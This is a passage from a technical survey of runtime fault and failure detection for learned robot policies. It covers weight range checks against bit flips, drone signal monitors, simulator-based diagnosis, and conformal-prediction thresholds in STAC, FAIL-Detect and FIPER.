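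The damage depends on which bit flips. One of the number formats tested has a sign bit, four bits for the whole number and eleven for the fraction. If a weight is 0.25, flipping its last fraction bit changes it to about 0.2505, which hardly matters. Flipping its highest whole-number bit changes it to 8.25, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −15.75. Most weights in these networks are close to zero, so a single weight of 8.25 can outweigh all the others in the sum it belongs to. The error can be even larger in a format with ten whole-number bits, where flipping the highest one would change 0.25 to 512.25. In the drone tests, the format with the narrowest range was consistently the most resilient.

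Small errors tend to be harmless, and some large ones are too. The early layers of the drone's network can discard a faulty value before it reaches the later layers. A wrong action at one step may not matter, because the policy can correct it at the next. In Grid World, a flip that affected only one step had a negligible effect on the success rate, while a flip that stayed in memory affected every later step and did much more harm.

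The detector that Wan and colleagues built looks only for large errors:

1. After training, record the smallest weight $a_i$ and the largest weight $b_i$ in each layer $i$.
2. Widen the range by 10%, to $(1.1a_i,\; 1.1b_i)$.
3. While the policy runs, compare each weight with its layer's range.
4. Skip the operations that involve a weight outside the range.

Skipping an operation has the same effect as setting the weight to zero, which is usually much closer to its correct value than 8.25 is.

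If a layer's weights run from −0.9 to 0.8, the permitted range is −0.99 to 0.88. The check catches 8.25 and −15.75 but misses a flip that turns 0.25 into 0.75, which triples the weight. To save hardware, the check ignores the fraction bits, so it would also let 0.9 through, even though that is above the limit.

Unlike monitors of behaviour, this check has a false alarm rate of zero without any calibration runs, because the weights of a frozen policy never change and so a healthy weight can't leave the range. By the same reasoning, any change to a weight is a fault, and an exact comparison with a stored copy would find every such fault. Wan and colleagues check the range instead because many flipped bits don't affect performance, and because the usual exact methods need extra bits or duplicate hardware.

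With faults in the weights, the range check doubled the success rate in Grid World and increased the drone's average distance before a collision by 39%. It added less than 3% to the running time. Both gains are relative to an unprotected faulty policy, so they don't show how close the policies came to fault-free performance or what share of the faults the check caught. The check can't detect a worn gear or a dirty lens, because neither changes the weights.

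*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) used the same 10% rule in federated reinforcement learning, where several agents train separately and a server averages their weights. With faults in the weights, the range check raised the success rate of 12 Grid World agents to 3.3 times its unprotected level and the flight distance of four drones to 1.4 times. The paper also used a performance model to estimate the effect of carrying three copies of the hardware instead. The extra weight and power use would make a DJI Spark drone's safe flight distance 87.8% shorter than with the range check.

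During training, the *FRL-FI* system uses the agents as a baseline for one another. In Grid World, it raises an alarm when an agent's reward has dropped by more than 25% for 50 episodes in a row. It attributes the fault to that agent if no others are affected, and to the server if more than half are.

### Signals between a drone's programs

In *MAVFI*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2021) injected faults into a drone that uses separate programs, rather than a learned policy, to build a map, plan a path and control the flight. They flipped one bit per flight and compared the results with 100 error-free flights. Errors in the map did little harm, because an obstacle fills many cells and the neighbouring ones were still correct. Errors in planning and control were more serious, making flights up to 57.3% longer and lowering the success rate by up to 8%.

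Their two detectors read the values that the programs pass to one another. A drone moves continuously, so these values normally change little from one step to the next, and the changes roughly follow a normal distribution. The first detector is a Shewhart chart for the changes in each signal, with limits at $n$ standard deviations. It keeps updating the mean $M_k$ as new readings $x_k$ arrive:

$$M_k = M_{k-1} + \frac{x_k - M_{k-1}}{k}.$$

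A similar formula updates the standard deviation. This saves memory, but a fault can distort the baseline. Suppose that the first 1,000 changes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a fault then causes a change of 50. If the detector includes this reading in its estimates, the standard deviation rises to 1.87, and a later fault must be nearly twice as large to trigger an alarm.

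The second detector is a small autoencoder that takes all the signals as input together, so it can also use the correlations between them. Its threshold is the highest reconstruction error in error-free flight. If the threshold comes from 100 flights and a new normal flight is exchangeable with them, each of the 101 flights is equally likely to have the highest error, so the new flight has a 1/101 chance, or about 1%, of raising a false alarm. The actual rate could be higher because Hsiao and colleagues trained both detectors in randomly generated environments and tested them in different ones, including a factory and a farm.

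An alarm makes the drone recompute the suspect values. A false alarm therefore uses only a little computing time, so an engineer can set a much tighter threshold than on a robot that stops to wait for a person. The Gaussian detector prevented up to 89.6% of the failures, and the autoencoder prevented all of them in its best case. The autoencoder also added less computation, at most 0.0062% compared with 2.22% for the Gaussian detector.

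The perfect result probably comes from a small number of failures. Each detector had 300 flights with faults in each environment. If 8% of these would have failed without protection, there were 24 failures to catch. A detector that misses 12% of failures would still catch all 24 about one time in 20.

### Faults that are harder to see

Flipped bits usually act at once, and the damaging ones cause large errors, but other faults grow slowly or appear only in some situations. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds several faults of this kind to trajectories, each with a known onset. One shrinks the robot's movements only when the action meets a certain condition. This fault looks like an occasional odd movement unless the monitor takes the action into account, in which case the same error appears every time the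 condition holds. The logs contain only the action the policy commanded, as on many real robots, so a monitor can't find the fault by reading what the motors did.

Another fault grows gradually from zero. Detectors designed for sudden outliers catch it late because the first faulty steps are almost normal. Part of this delay is unavoidable, since it is measured from the start of the fault, when there is nothing yet to detect.

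Some injected faults are less realistic because they edit a recording without rerunning the policy. On a real robot, a wrong sensor reading changes the next action, which changes the next state. A monitor that detects faults in edited recordings may do better or worse when the policy reacts to the fault.

*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) notes that testing each fault at only one magnitude shows whether a method can detect a fault of that size, but not the smallest fault it could detect. A fairer test increases the fault in steps, as Greenberg and Mannor did with motor costs.

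### Recorded movements and timing drift

A record of normal movement can also serve as the baseline. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, ran a frozen policy once in a fault-free simulator and saved the position $q_d$ and velocity $\dot q_d$ of every joint. In later runs they compute the error

$$r = (\dot q_d - \dot q) + \Lambda\,(q_d - q),$$

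where $q$ and $\dot q$ are the current values and $\Lambda$ sets the weight of the position error for each joint. A second controller learns from $r$ to correct the policy's actions, and ignores errors below a fixed limit.

The obvious way to make this comparison is step by step, with step 300 of the new run against step 300 of the recording. The trouble is that small differences in speed add up. Suppose that a leg joint swings back and forth in a sine wave of amplitude $A$, once every 20 steps, and that in a new run each swing takes 20.4 steps. If the new run is $\Delta$ swings behind, the largest difference in position around that time is

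$$2A\sin(\pi\Delta).$$

After 100 steps the run is about a tenth of a swing behind, and the difference is $0.6A$. After 510 steps it is exactly half a swing behind, and the difference reaches its maximum of $2A$, even though every swing has the right shape. If healthy runs vary in speed by 2%, a threshold wide enough to avoid false alarms late in the run will accept almost any position of the leg.

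Jayasinghe and colleagues therefore compare movements at the same point in the stride, or phase. They estimate the phase from the angle and velocity of one main joint and look up the closest phase in the recording. In tests with HalfCheetah, this restored performance better than comparing by time step when faults increased joint damping or friction, but the two methods did about equally well in some other conditions. Shifting the phase by 10% or 15% of a stride usually made only a moderate difference.

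Matching by phase can make a fault that only slows the robot nearly invisible. In the sine-wave example, it would remove almost all of the position error and leave only a 2% difference in velocity. A monitor that uses phase should therefore also check the pace, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do with their estimate of progress. The nearest-image method in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* needs neither time nor phase, but it can't detect when familiar images appear in the wrong order.

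The study measures recovery but doesn't report false alarm rates or detection delays. With one actuator fault, the correction raised HalfCheetah's average return from 3,612 to 7,239. The correction has little effect until the reward has stayed low for a while, so detection depends mostly on the reward. A threshold on $r$ would need to account for how much healthy runs differ from one another, which can't be estimated from a single recorded run.

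### Finding the first faulty step

Natan, Stern and Kalech (2024), in *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions*, find where a run went wrong by using a simulator that can predict the robot's movements exactly. Their method needs no knowledge of what faults look like. It starts the simulator in the same state as the real run, lets the policy choose the actions, and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. It records the last state that matches and stops at the first that doesn't.

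The paper's example is MountainCar, a simulated car that has to build up speed between two hills. In a normal run, the car accelerates to the left at steps 6, 7 and 8. A fault makes it do nothing instead. The record contains only the starting state and the states after steps 5, 7 and 10. The state after step 5 matches the simulation and the state after step 7 doesn't, so the method returns steps 5, 6 and 7 as candidates. The paper's own proof rules out step 5, because the fault must come after the last matching state. Choosing between steps 6 and 7 requires another observation or some idea of what the fault might be.

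A second method simulates every fault on a list of candidates and discards those that disagree with the observations. In the example, one candidate makes the car do nothing when it should accelerate to the right. The method discards it at step 5, because the car should already have accelerated by then. Another candidate replaces left with right and is discarded at step 7, which leaves the correct fault. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

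Both methods assume that the simulator is deterministic and that a faulty action goes wrong in the same way every time. Any difference then counts as a fault, so there is no threshold to set. But a real robot never matches a simulation exactly, and even simulations on two computers may not match. Gou and Lu found that two builds of the same physics simulator differed by $8.9\times10^{-16}$ after one step, and runs with the same random seed no longer gave the same results. A tolerance would absorb such differences at first, but they can grow over a long run, and choosing the tolerance means setting a threshold again.

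### Silent faults during training

Gou and Lu corrupted the data passing between the simulator and the training program in 900 runs, so their main experiment concerns training rather than a policy already in use. Each fault altered anywhere from one value to every value it could reach, and none raised an error message.

Such faults also happen by accident. In one mode, version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, omitted the first reward from most of the episode totals it logged. Version 1.22 of a related library, PettingZoo, converted some continuous actions to whole numbers.

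The checks gave very different results:

| Check | Faulty runs caught |
|---|---|
| Return rises by a preset amount during training | at most 10% with partial faults; 33% to 48% when every value was wrong |
| Final return is within three standard deviations of ten fault-free runs | at most 21% with partial faults |
| Final weights are identical to those of a fault-free run with the same seed | 888 of 900 |
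| Simulator's and trainer's records of each step agree | all 585 runs that had both records |

The learning curves did not reveal most faults because fault-free runs vary so much. On HalfCheetah, changing one value moved the final return by a median of 85, while the standard deviation across fault-free seeds was 146.

The five policies that passed both checks of the learning curve but did badly in the clean simulator all came from Pendulum, where 255 faulty runs had passed. The faults may have harmed them, or they may just have had unlucky seeds, and Gou and Lu's 13 fault-free runs are too few to tell. If 2% of healthy seeds did equally badly, the same share as five in 255, a set of 13 runs would contain no such seed 77% of the time. Gou and Lu would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Because the limit of three standard deviations was calculated from only ten runs, about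 0.9% of normally distributed healthy scores, or about two in 255, would fall below it anyway.

Comparing each faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same seed removes the variation between seeds, because training on one machine is deterministic. In the 12 runs where the weights matched those of the fault-free run, the fault had altered an observation that the training program never read. Different weights show that something changed, but the change may not have harmed the policy.

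Gou and Lu's step ledger doesn't need a fault-free run. It compares the simulator's step records of what it sent and received with the trainer's, and any difference between the two is a fault. It found the exact step and field of every fault and raised no false alarms in 81 fault-free runs. On Pendulum, it added a median of 3% to the training time.

A robot with a frozen policy could keep the same two records, one at the robot and one at the policy. Comparing them would reveal a camera image that arrives a step late or a command that changes on its way to the robot. It would not reveal a worn motor that carries out only half of a correctly received command, because the records would still match.

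## Thresholds calibrated on successful robot runs, 2024 to 2025

When a gripper wears out or a policy samples a bad action, the policy's weights stay in range and the records at both ends of the data link still agree. Detecting these faults requires a score for the robot's behaviour and a threshold for that score. The Georgia Tech feeding monitor had a good score and a threshold that varied with the state of the task, but no rule for choosing the threshold's margin. In 2024 and 2025, two groups working on learned robot policies used conformal prediction as their rule. This method ranks the scores of successful runs and uses the ranking to set a threshold for a target false alarm rate, whatever the shape of the scores' distribution.

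### The ranking argument

Record $n$ successful runs and keep only the highest score from each. Suppose that a new normal run is exchangeable with them, so that reordering the $n+1$ runs would not change their joint distribution. If no two scores are equal, the new run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. For a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, sort the calibration scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score with rank

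$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The new run raises a false alarm only if its highest score lands in one of the $n+1-k$ places above the threshold. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, prove that the chance of this is exactly

$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1} = \frac{\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

For example, suppose nine successful runs have highest scores of 1.8, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5, 2.7, 2.9, 3.3 and 4.6, and the operator accepts a false alarm rate of 20%. Then $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$ and the threshold is 3.3. A tenth normal run exceeds it only if its score is one of the two highest of the ten, which has a probability of 2 in 10. The unusually high score of 4.6 does not raise this threshold, but it would raise one based on the mean and standard deviation.

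Taking the highest score of each run also accounts for repeated checks. A run with 200 checks has more chances of a high score than a run with 20, but the calibration runs were also checked repeatedly, so their highest scores already reflect this. Greenberg and Mannor's BFAR does the same by keeping the smallest p-value of each simulated history, but conformal prediction doesn't need the simulation.

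Exchangeable runs don't have to be independent. A camera that has been slightly crooked all along affects every run, but the runs are still exchangeable because their order doesn't matter. If someone knocks the camera after the calibration runs, the new runs differ from the old ones and the argument fails. Scores at the start of a task may also behave quite differently from scores at the end, so the time steps within a run aren't exchangeable, and the method ranks whole runs instead.

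### How many successful runs a threshold needs

A finite threshold exists only if $k \le n$, which requires $(n+1)\alpha \ge 1$. A 5% level therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a 1% level needs at least 99. With 18 runs and a 5% level, $k$ is 19, but there are only 18 scores. The only threshold that then satisfies the guarantee is infinite, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

Adding runs beyond 19 can move the expected false alarm rate away from its 5% target. The rate is exactly 5% with 19 runs, 1 in 39 (2.6%) with 38, and 2 in 40 (5%) with 39. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the gap between the expected rate and the target, which is always less than $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ runs.

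A more serious limitation is that the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that an operator might have collected. Any real operator has just one. With 19 runs, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. Consider the level that 10% of normal runs exceed. If all 19 calibration runs happen to stay below that level, so does the threshold, and the true false alarm rate is above 10%. For independent runs, the chance of this is

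$$0.9^{19} = 0.135.$$

So about 13.5% of calibration sets give a false alarm rate more than twice the target. By the same reasoning, 38% give a rate above 5%, and 1.4% above 20%.

For larger calibration sets, the share of normal runs without an alarm follows a beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$, again if the runs are independent and have no ties. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general theorem. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) applies the same distribution to a threshold for unfamiliar inputs to a controller, and suggests using it to plan how much data to collect. For a 5% target, it gives these figures:

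| Calibration runs | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of the true false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | 13.5% |
| 39 | 38 | 3.4 points | 8.8% |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 199 | 190 | 1.5 points | 0.4% |
| 999 | 950 | 0.7 points | negligible |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. Collecting that many is easy in a simulator, but 1,000 successful two-minute runs on a real robot would take about 33 hours, not counting failed runs or the time to reset the scene.

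An operator can also ask for the kind of guarantee that Gandy and Kvaløy proposed for control charts, under which 90% of users each get a false alarm rate no higher than the level they chose. For a 5% level, the operator can set the threshold at the highest score from 45 independent runs, because $0.95^{45}$ is just under 0.10. This threshold is higher than one that only keeps the average false alarm rate at 5%. The average rate falls to 1 in 46, or 2.2%, and the monitor catches fewer faults or catches them later.

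### Disagreement between successive plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, used conformal prediction to set the threshold of a detector called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents the same detector. STAC is for policies that plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then plan again. In one task, the policy plans 16 actions and carries out eight, so each plan overlaps with the next for eight actions. STAC measures how much the two plans differ over those eight actions.

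Agia and colleagues hypothesize that a policy in familiar conditions implicitly predicts where its actions will lead, so its next plan continues the last one. They suggest that in unfamiliar conditions the robot ends up somewhere the policy didn't predict, so the new plan contradicts the old one. They support this hypothesis with experiments.

Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because these policies draw their plans at random. A policy that is equally willing to pass an obstacle on the left or the right would seem to change its mind half the time. STAC therefore draws a whole batch of plans at each of the two moments, either 32 or 256 depending on the task, and compares the batches. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy,

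$$D = \overline{\kappa(a,a')} + \overline{\kappa(b,b')} - 2\,\overline{\kappa(a,b)}, \qquad \kappa(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta},$$

where $a$ and $a'$ come from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ come from the new one, and the bars are averages over pairs. The function $\kappa$ is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose a plan is a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right, and $\beta = 1$. If both batches are half left and half right, $D$ is 0. If the old batch is evenly split and the new one is all right, $D$ is 0.49, so settling on one side raises $D$. If the policy switches from all left to all right, $D$ is 1.96. A healthy policy may settle once or twice per run, while one that keeps switching builds up a large total $D$.

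STAC adds up these distances from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a constant threshold. Because a distance can't be negative, the total never falls, so its final value is also the highest score of the run. Agia and colleagues can therefore calibrate the threshold on the final totals of successful runs, and the ranking argument covers every check along the way. (The study also tries a distance based on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Estimates of it from small batches can come out slightly negative, so for that version the argument is only approximate.)

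A constant threshold delays detection, and the delay is longer for earlier faults. Suppose that the plans of a healthy policy disagree by 0.1 per step, that a run lasts 100 steps, and that the threshold for total disagreement is 12. If a fault doubles the disagreement per step at step 50, the total takes another 35 steps to climb from 5 to 12. The same fault at step 10 takes 55 steps to detect, because the total has only reached 1. A threshold that stayed 2 above the normal running total would detect either fault in 20 steps.

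### Erratic failures and confident ones

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on three simulated tasks and a real one, in which a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. They made the policies fail by changing the size of objects or putting them in unfamiliar places. For the simulated tasks, they set each threshold at the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs.

STAC worked well when the failing policy behaved erratically. In a task where two robots close a box, it caught 99% of such failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. Detectors that measured how unfamiliar the camera images looked did much worse, because they flagged every successful run with a box of unfamiliar size.

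STAC caught few failures when the policy was confidently wrong. In another task, two robots had to cover a box with a blanket. The policy often put the blanket in the wrong place without hesitation, and STAC caught only 12% of the failures. Agia and colleagues therefore paired it with a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. The pair, called Sentinel, caught 88% of the failures in this task, with false alarms in 11% of successful runs. The vision-language model they used for the box-closing task, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, so it suits only failures that don't need an immediate response.

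On the real robot, STAC caught eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Sentinel caught all ten, also with one false alarm. These are small numbers, and the calibration set had only ten runs. The formula gives no finite threshold for a 5% level with so few runs, because even a threshold set at the highest of the ten scores gives an average false alarm rate of 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

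A related mistake is easy to make with larger sets. The paper's main text uses the plain 95% quantile, while its proof uses the corrected rank. For 50 runs, the corrected rank is 49. A threshold at the 48th score would give an average false-alarm rate of 3 in 51, or 5.9%. The difference is small here but matters more as $n$ shrinks.

The guarantee is also limited to STAC. Agia and colleagues make no formal claim about its combination with the vision-language model. If each had a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate could reach 10%.

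### Scores learned from successful data

In their experiments with towels and square pegs, Xu and colleagues tested a 2025 system called FAIL-Detect. Unlike STAC, it can use a learned score and varies its threshold over the run. The study compares nine scores, including STAC's, and six come from networks trained only on successful demonstrations. The two that did best in simulation were logpZO, which the study introduced, and random network distillation, which the later monitor FIPER also uses.

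The input to logpZO is an observation $O$, made up of image features and the positions of the robot's joints over the last two time steps. The method uses flow matching, a technique for training a network to turn one distribution into another:

1. Take an observation $O$ from a successful demonstration and draw a vector $Z$ of the same length from a standard normal distribution.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between them, $O + s(Z-O)$, with $s$ between 0 and 1.
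3. Train a network $f$ to predict the direction $Z - O$ from that point and the value of $s$.
4. During a new run, give the network the current observation with $s = 0$, and take one full step in the direction it predicts: $\hat Z = O + f(O, 0)$.
5. Use the squared length $\lVert \hat Z \rVert^2$ as the score.

The name logpZO comes from the logarithm of the probability density of $\hat Z$, which for a standard normal distribution is $-\lVert \hat Z\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant. Xu and colleagues reason that familiar observations land where normal noise is common and unfamiliar ones land far from the origin. They also tested a method that computes the density of the observation itself. That method must add up a quantity along the whole path from observation to noise, and this quantity is hard to estimate when observations have many dimensions. Because logpZO uses a single step, it avoids this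 calculation.

The score may work for a simpler reason. At $s = 0$ the network receives only the observation. If training pairs each observation with independent noise, as is usual, the noise is unpredictable and averages zero, so the best prediction of $Z - O$ is $-O$. A perfectly trained network would then give $\hat Z = 0$ for every familiar observation. The score therefore measures prediction error, which is small where the network had training data and larger for unfamiliar observations. In one dimension, for example, the network might output −1.45 for a familiar observation of 1.5, so $\hat Z$ would be 0.05 and the score 0.0025. For an unfamiliar observation of 6 it might output −3.5, so $\hat Z$ would be 2.5 and the score 6.25.

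That would make logpZO a close relative of random network distillation, whose score is the error of a trained network $f_\theta$ in predicting the output of a frozen random one, $f_T$:

$$\lVert f_T(A,O) - f_\theta(A,O)\rVert^2.$$

Unlike logpZO, this score includes the planned actions $A$, so it can respond to an odd action in a familiar scene before the action changes what the robot observes.

On one graphics processor, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per time step in a simulated task, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which has to draw a batch of plans each time. Xu and colleagues used batches of 256 throughout, but Agia and colleagues had used 32 on two of their tasks, so smaller batches might narrow the gap. STAC was too slow for the real robot in Xu and colleagues' study, so the study has no STAC results for that robot.

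### A band that follows the run

FAIL-Detect sets a threshold for each time step by adapting the method that Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed for whole curves, such as children's growth records. Their prediction set is a band, which contains every curve that stays between two limits at every moment. This is convenient for a monitor because each check needs only the current score and the current limit. With a set of another shape, judging a score could also require the scores at other times.

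FAIL-Detect needs only an upper limit, since low scores are harmless. It builds one in five steps:

1. Split the successful calibration runs at random into groups A and B.
2. Compute the mean score $\mu_t$ of group A at each time step $t$.
3. Choose a width function $w_t$, also from group A, that describes how much the limit should widen at each step.
4. For each run $j$ in group B, with scores $s_{j,t}$, find its largest deviation above the mean, measured in units of the width:

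$$d_j = \max_t \frac{s_{j,t} - \mu_t}{w_t}.$$

5. Set $h$ to the deviation at the conformal rank among the runs in group B, and use the threshold $\eta_t = \mu_t + h\,w_t$.

The numerator in step 4 above is the score minus the mean. The paper prints it as the mean minus the score, which would measure how far a run drops below the mean, the wrong quantity for an upper limit. With the numerator above, a new run stays below $\eta_t$ at every step exactly when its own largest deviation is at most $h$, so each run can be summarized by one number and the ranking argument applies.

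The split is necessary because the mean $\mu_t$ and the width $w_t$ are fitted to the runs in group A, which would therefore deviate less than a new run. The mean and width are not fitted to the runs in group B or to the new run.

Xu and colleagues use two width functions. One is constant, so the limit stays at the same height above the mean. The other is the largest distance from the mean at each time step among the runs in group A, excluding the most extreme runs. With this second function, the limit is looser where successful runs differ more.

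The choice of width can decide whether a monitor detects a fault. In the earlier example, an arm's normal score averages 1 in the air and 5 while it pushes. With a constant width, nearly all the largest deviations come from pushing, where the score varies more. If the limit ends up 3.5 above the mean, the thresholds are 4.5 in the air and 8.5 while pushing, and the monitor misses a mid-air collision with a score of 4. With widths equal to the standard deviations, 0.2 and 1, and an $h$ of 3.5, the thresholds are 1.7 and 8.5, and the monitor detects the collision.

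The guarantee holds for any width function, however poor. A bad one just puts the slack in the wrong places.

### What the guarantee covers

STAC and FAIL-Detect both guarantee that a new successful run, if exchangeable with the calibration runs, has at most probability $\alpha$ of raising one or more alarms, on average over calibration sets.

The guarantee places no limit on the number of failures that a monitor misses. A monitor that scored each run with a random number would have the same guarantee, and with $\alpha = 5\%$ it would catch about 5% of failures. A detector's usefulness depends entirely on its score, and only tests on failed runs can show how good that score is. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would require examples of failure for calibration, or assumptions about what failures look like.

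Nor does the guarantee cover successful runs in changed conditions, where the exchangeability assumption no longer holds.

### FAIL-Detect in simulation

The simulated tasks came from Robomimic, a public benchmark. A robot had to put a square nut on a rod, move a can to a smaller bin, assemble a frame and hang tools on it, or pass a hammer from one arm to the other. In half of the tests, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm partway through the run, as if someone had bumped it. For policies trained by flow matching, they used 523 to 693 successful runs to set the height of each band, and 1,000 or 2,000 runs for testing.

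Balanced accuracy averaged about 75% over these settings when the best score for each setting was chosen after the tests. An engineer who had to choose one score beforehand could expect somewhat lower accuracy.

The study also reports a weighted accuracy, which weights the true positive rate by the share of runs that succeed and the true negative rate (the share of successful runs without an alarm) by the share that fail. The rarer outcome therefore counts for more. On the can task in ordinary conditions, 98% of runs succeed, so this measure depends almost entirely on how many failures a monitor catches, with little penalty for false alarms.

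In 16 comparisons, covering two accuracy measures in each of eight settings, logpZO came first in ten, random network distillation in four and STAC in three, counting ties. The alarms also tended to make physical sense. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, logpZO's score jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper and when the arms dropped the hammer.

No single value of $\alpha$ was best for every task. Raising $\alpha$ from 1% to 20% improved the weighted accuracy of random network distillation from 0.33 to 0.58 on the tool task in ordinary conditions, but lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.79 on the hammer task with the raised camera. Tuning $\alpha$ on results like these would require labelled failures, and the method is meant to work without them. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ according to how serious a false alarm would be.

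They replaced STAC's constant threshold with a time-varying band to separate the effect of the band from that of the scores. Times in the table are in simulation steps.

| Task | Average length of successful runs | Weighted accuracy, constant threshold | Weighted accuracy, varying band | Detection time, constant threshold | Detection time, varying band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | 151 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 352 | 119 |
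| Nut, camera raised | 195 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 373 | 118 |
| Hammer | 469 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 655 | 313 |
| Hammer, camera raised | 484 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 638 | 241 |
| Tools | 480 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 662 | 295 |
| Tools, camera raised | 505 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 675 | 304 |
| Can | 116 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 384 | 306 |
| Can, camera raised | 116 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 386 | 208 |

In all eight settings, the average alarm with the constant threshold came after a successful run would have finished, which is too late to be of much use. A constant threshold on a running total is expected to cause this delay. The varying band raised alarms earlier in every setting, and in six of them the average alarm came before a typical successful run ended.

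The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy improved in five of the eight settings, by 0.03 or less in three of those five, and got worse in the rest. Xu and colleagues count 13 of the 16 comparisons in favour of the varying band, but eight of those 13 concern timing, and an early alarm is only an advantage if it is correct. The safest conclusion is that the band makes STAC raise alarms earlier, but its effect on accuracy depends on the task.

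### Real towels and small calibration sets

The real-world tests used a station with two robot arms. In one task, the arms folded a red towel twice and pushed it to the corner of the table. In the other, one arm stood a fallen cup upright while the other wiped up the spill. Xu and colleagues made the towel task harder by having a person pull the towel after the first fold, or by starting with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula beside it. For the spill task, they supplied an unfamiliar green towel.

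With the best score again chosen separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 74%. In 12 comparisons, logpZO came first in five, a related flow-based score in three, and PCA-kmeans, which measures distance from familiar clusters, in two. These rankings are much less certain than those from simulation, because each setting had only 20 or 50 test runs. One set of 20 runs with the pulled towel contained five failures, so detecting or missing a single failure changed the true positive rate by 20 percentage points.

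Bands calibrated in ordinary conditions had worked well in simulation when the camera was raised. On the real robot, the true negative rate for some scores fell to zero in the changed scenes.

The guarantee never applied to these runs, so they did not break it. Even the successful runs often had higher scores than the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues suggest that the real policies were more sensitive to the changes they were tested under than the simulated policies were to a moved camera.

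The study also calibrated new bands on successful runs from the changed scene. This generally helped, but there were few such runs. The table shows how many runs were used to set the height of each band, and the lowest average false alarm rate that a finite threshold could guarantee with that number.

| Changed scene | Source of the calibration runs | Runs that set the height | Lowest rate a finite threshold can guarantee |
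|---|---|---|---|
| Towel pulled by a person | either source | 23 | 4.2% |
| Crumpled towel | ordinary scene | 23 | 4.2% |
| Crumpled towel | changed scene | 13 | 7.1% |
| Green towel | ordinary scene | 16 | 5.9% |
| Green towel | changed scene | 10 | 9.1% |

Three of these bands use fewer than 19 calibration runs, so they can't have the 5% guarantee that the study aimed for, even if conditions stay the same. The figures in the last column also assume that the threshold is the highest deviation. The paper describes a plain 95% quantile, which for 23 runs could mean the second-highest deviation and an average false-alarm rate of 2 in 24, or 8.3%. The means are even less reliable. For the two bands calibrated in changed scenes with fewer than 19 runs, each mean came from only four runs.

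More calibration runs would fix this, but successful runs are hardest to collect when the policy often fails, which is also when the operator needs them most. With the green towel, the diffusion policy succeeded in about half of its attempts. Collecting 19 successes would take about 40 attempts, plus a few more to compute the mean, and someone would have to clean up after each attempt.

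## Separating harmless novelty from failure, 2025 to 2026

In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, some scores raised an alarm in every successful run in certain changed scenes. Such false alarms are the main objection to relying on a fault-free baseline. A learned policy often handles situations absent from its baseline, so a monitor that treats every deviation as a failure will interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. The objection is strongest for vision-language-action models, which people use for tasks that nobody has recorded. *SAFE* (2025) describes treating every unseen situation as a failure as overly restrictive for such policies.

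In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, policies tested on five tasks still succeeded in 29% to 67% of the runs with altered objects or positions. PCA-kmeans, which scores an observation by its distance from familiar clusters, caught 99% of the failures on average but also flagged 76% of the successful runs.

Some researchers have responded by making better use of normal data, keeping the baseline but looking for further evidence that a deviation is harmful. Others record both failures and successes and train a detector to tell them apart.

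### Novel images and scattered actions

FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is uncertain. Like STAC, it monitors policies that generate their plans by random sampling.

FIPER measures novelty by applying random network distillation to the policy's own image features. Training has shaped these features to keep what matters for choosing actions, so a change in the background should affect them less than it affects the raw image. Reusing the policy's image encoder also allows the novelty score to be trained on very few runs.

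To measure uncertainty, FIPER computes an entropy from a batch of sampled plans:

1. Draw 30 to 256 plans for the current observation, depending on the task.
2. For each future step in the plans, divide the space of gripper positions into cells. The cell size is a fixed fraction of the range of actions in the calibration runs.
3. Find the share $p_c$ of plans that fall in each cell $c$, and compute
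$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$
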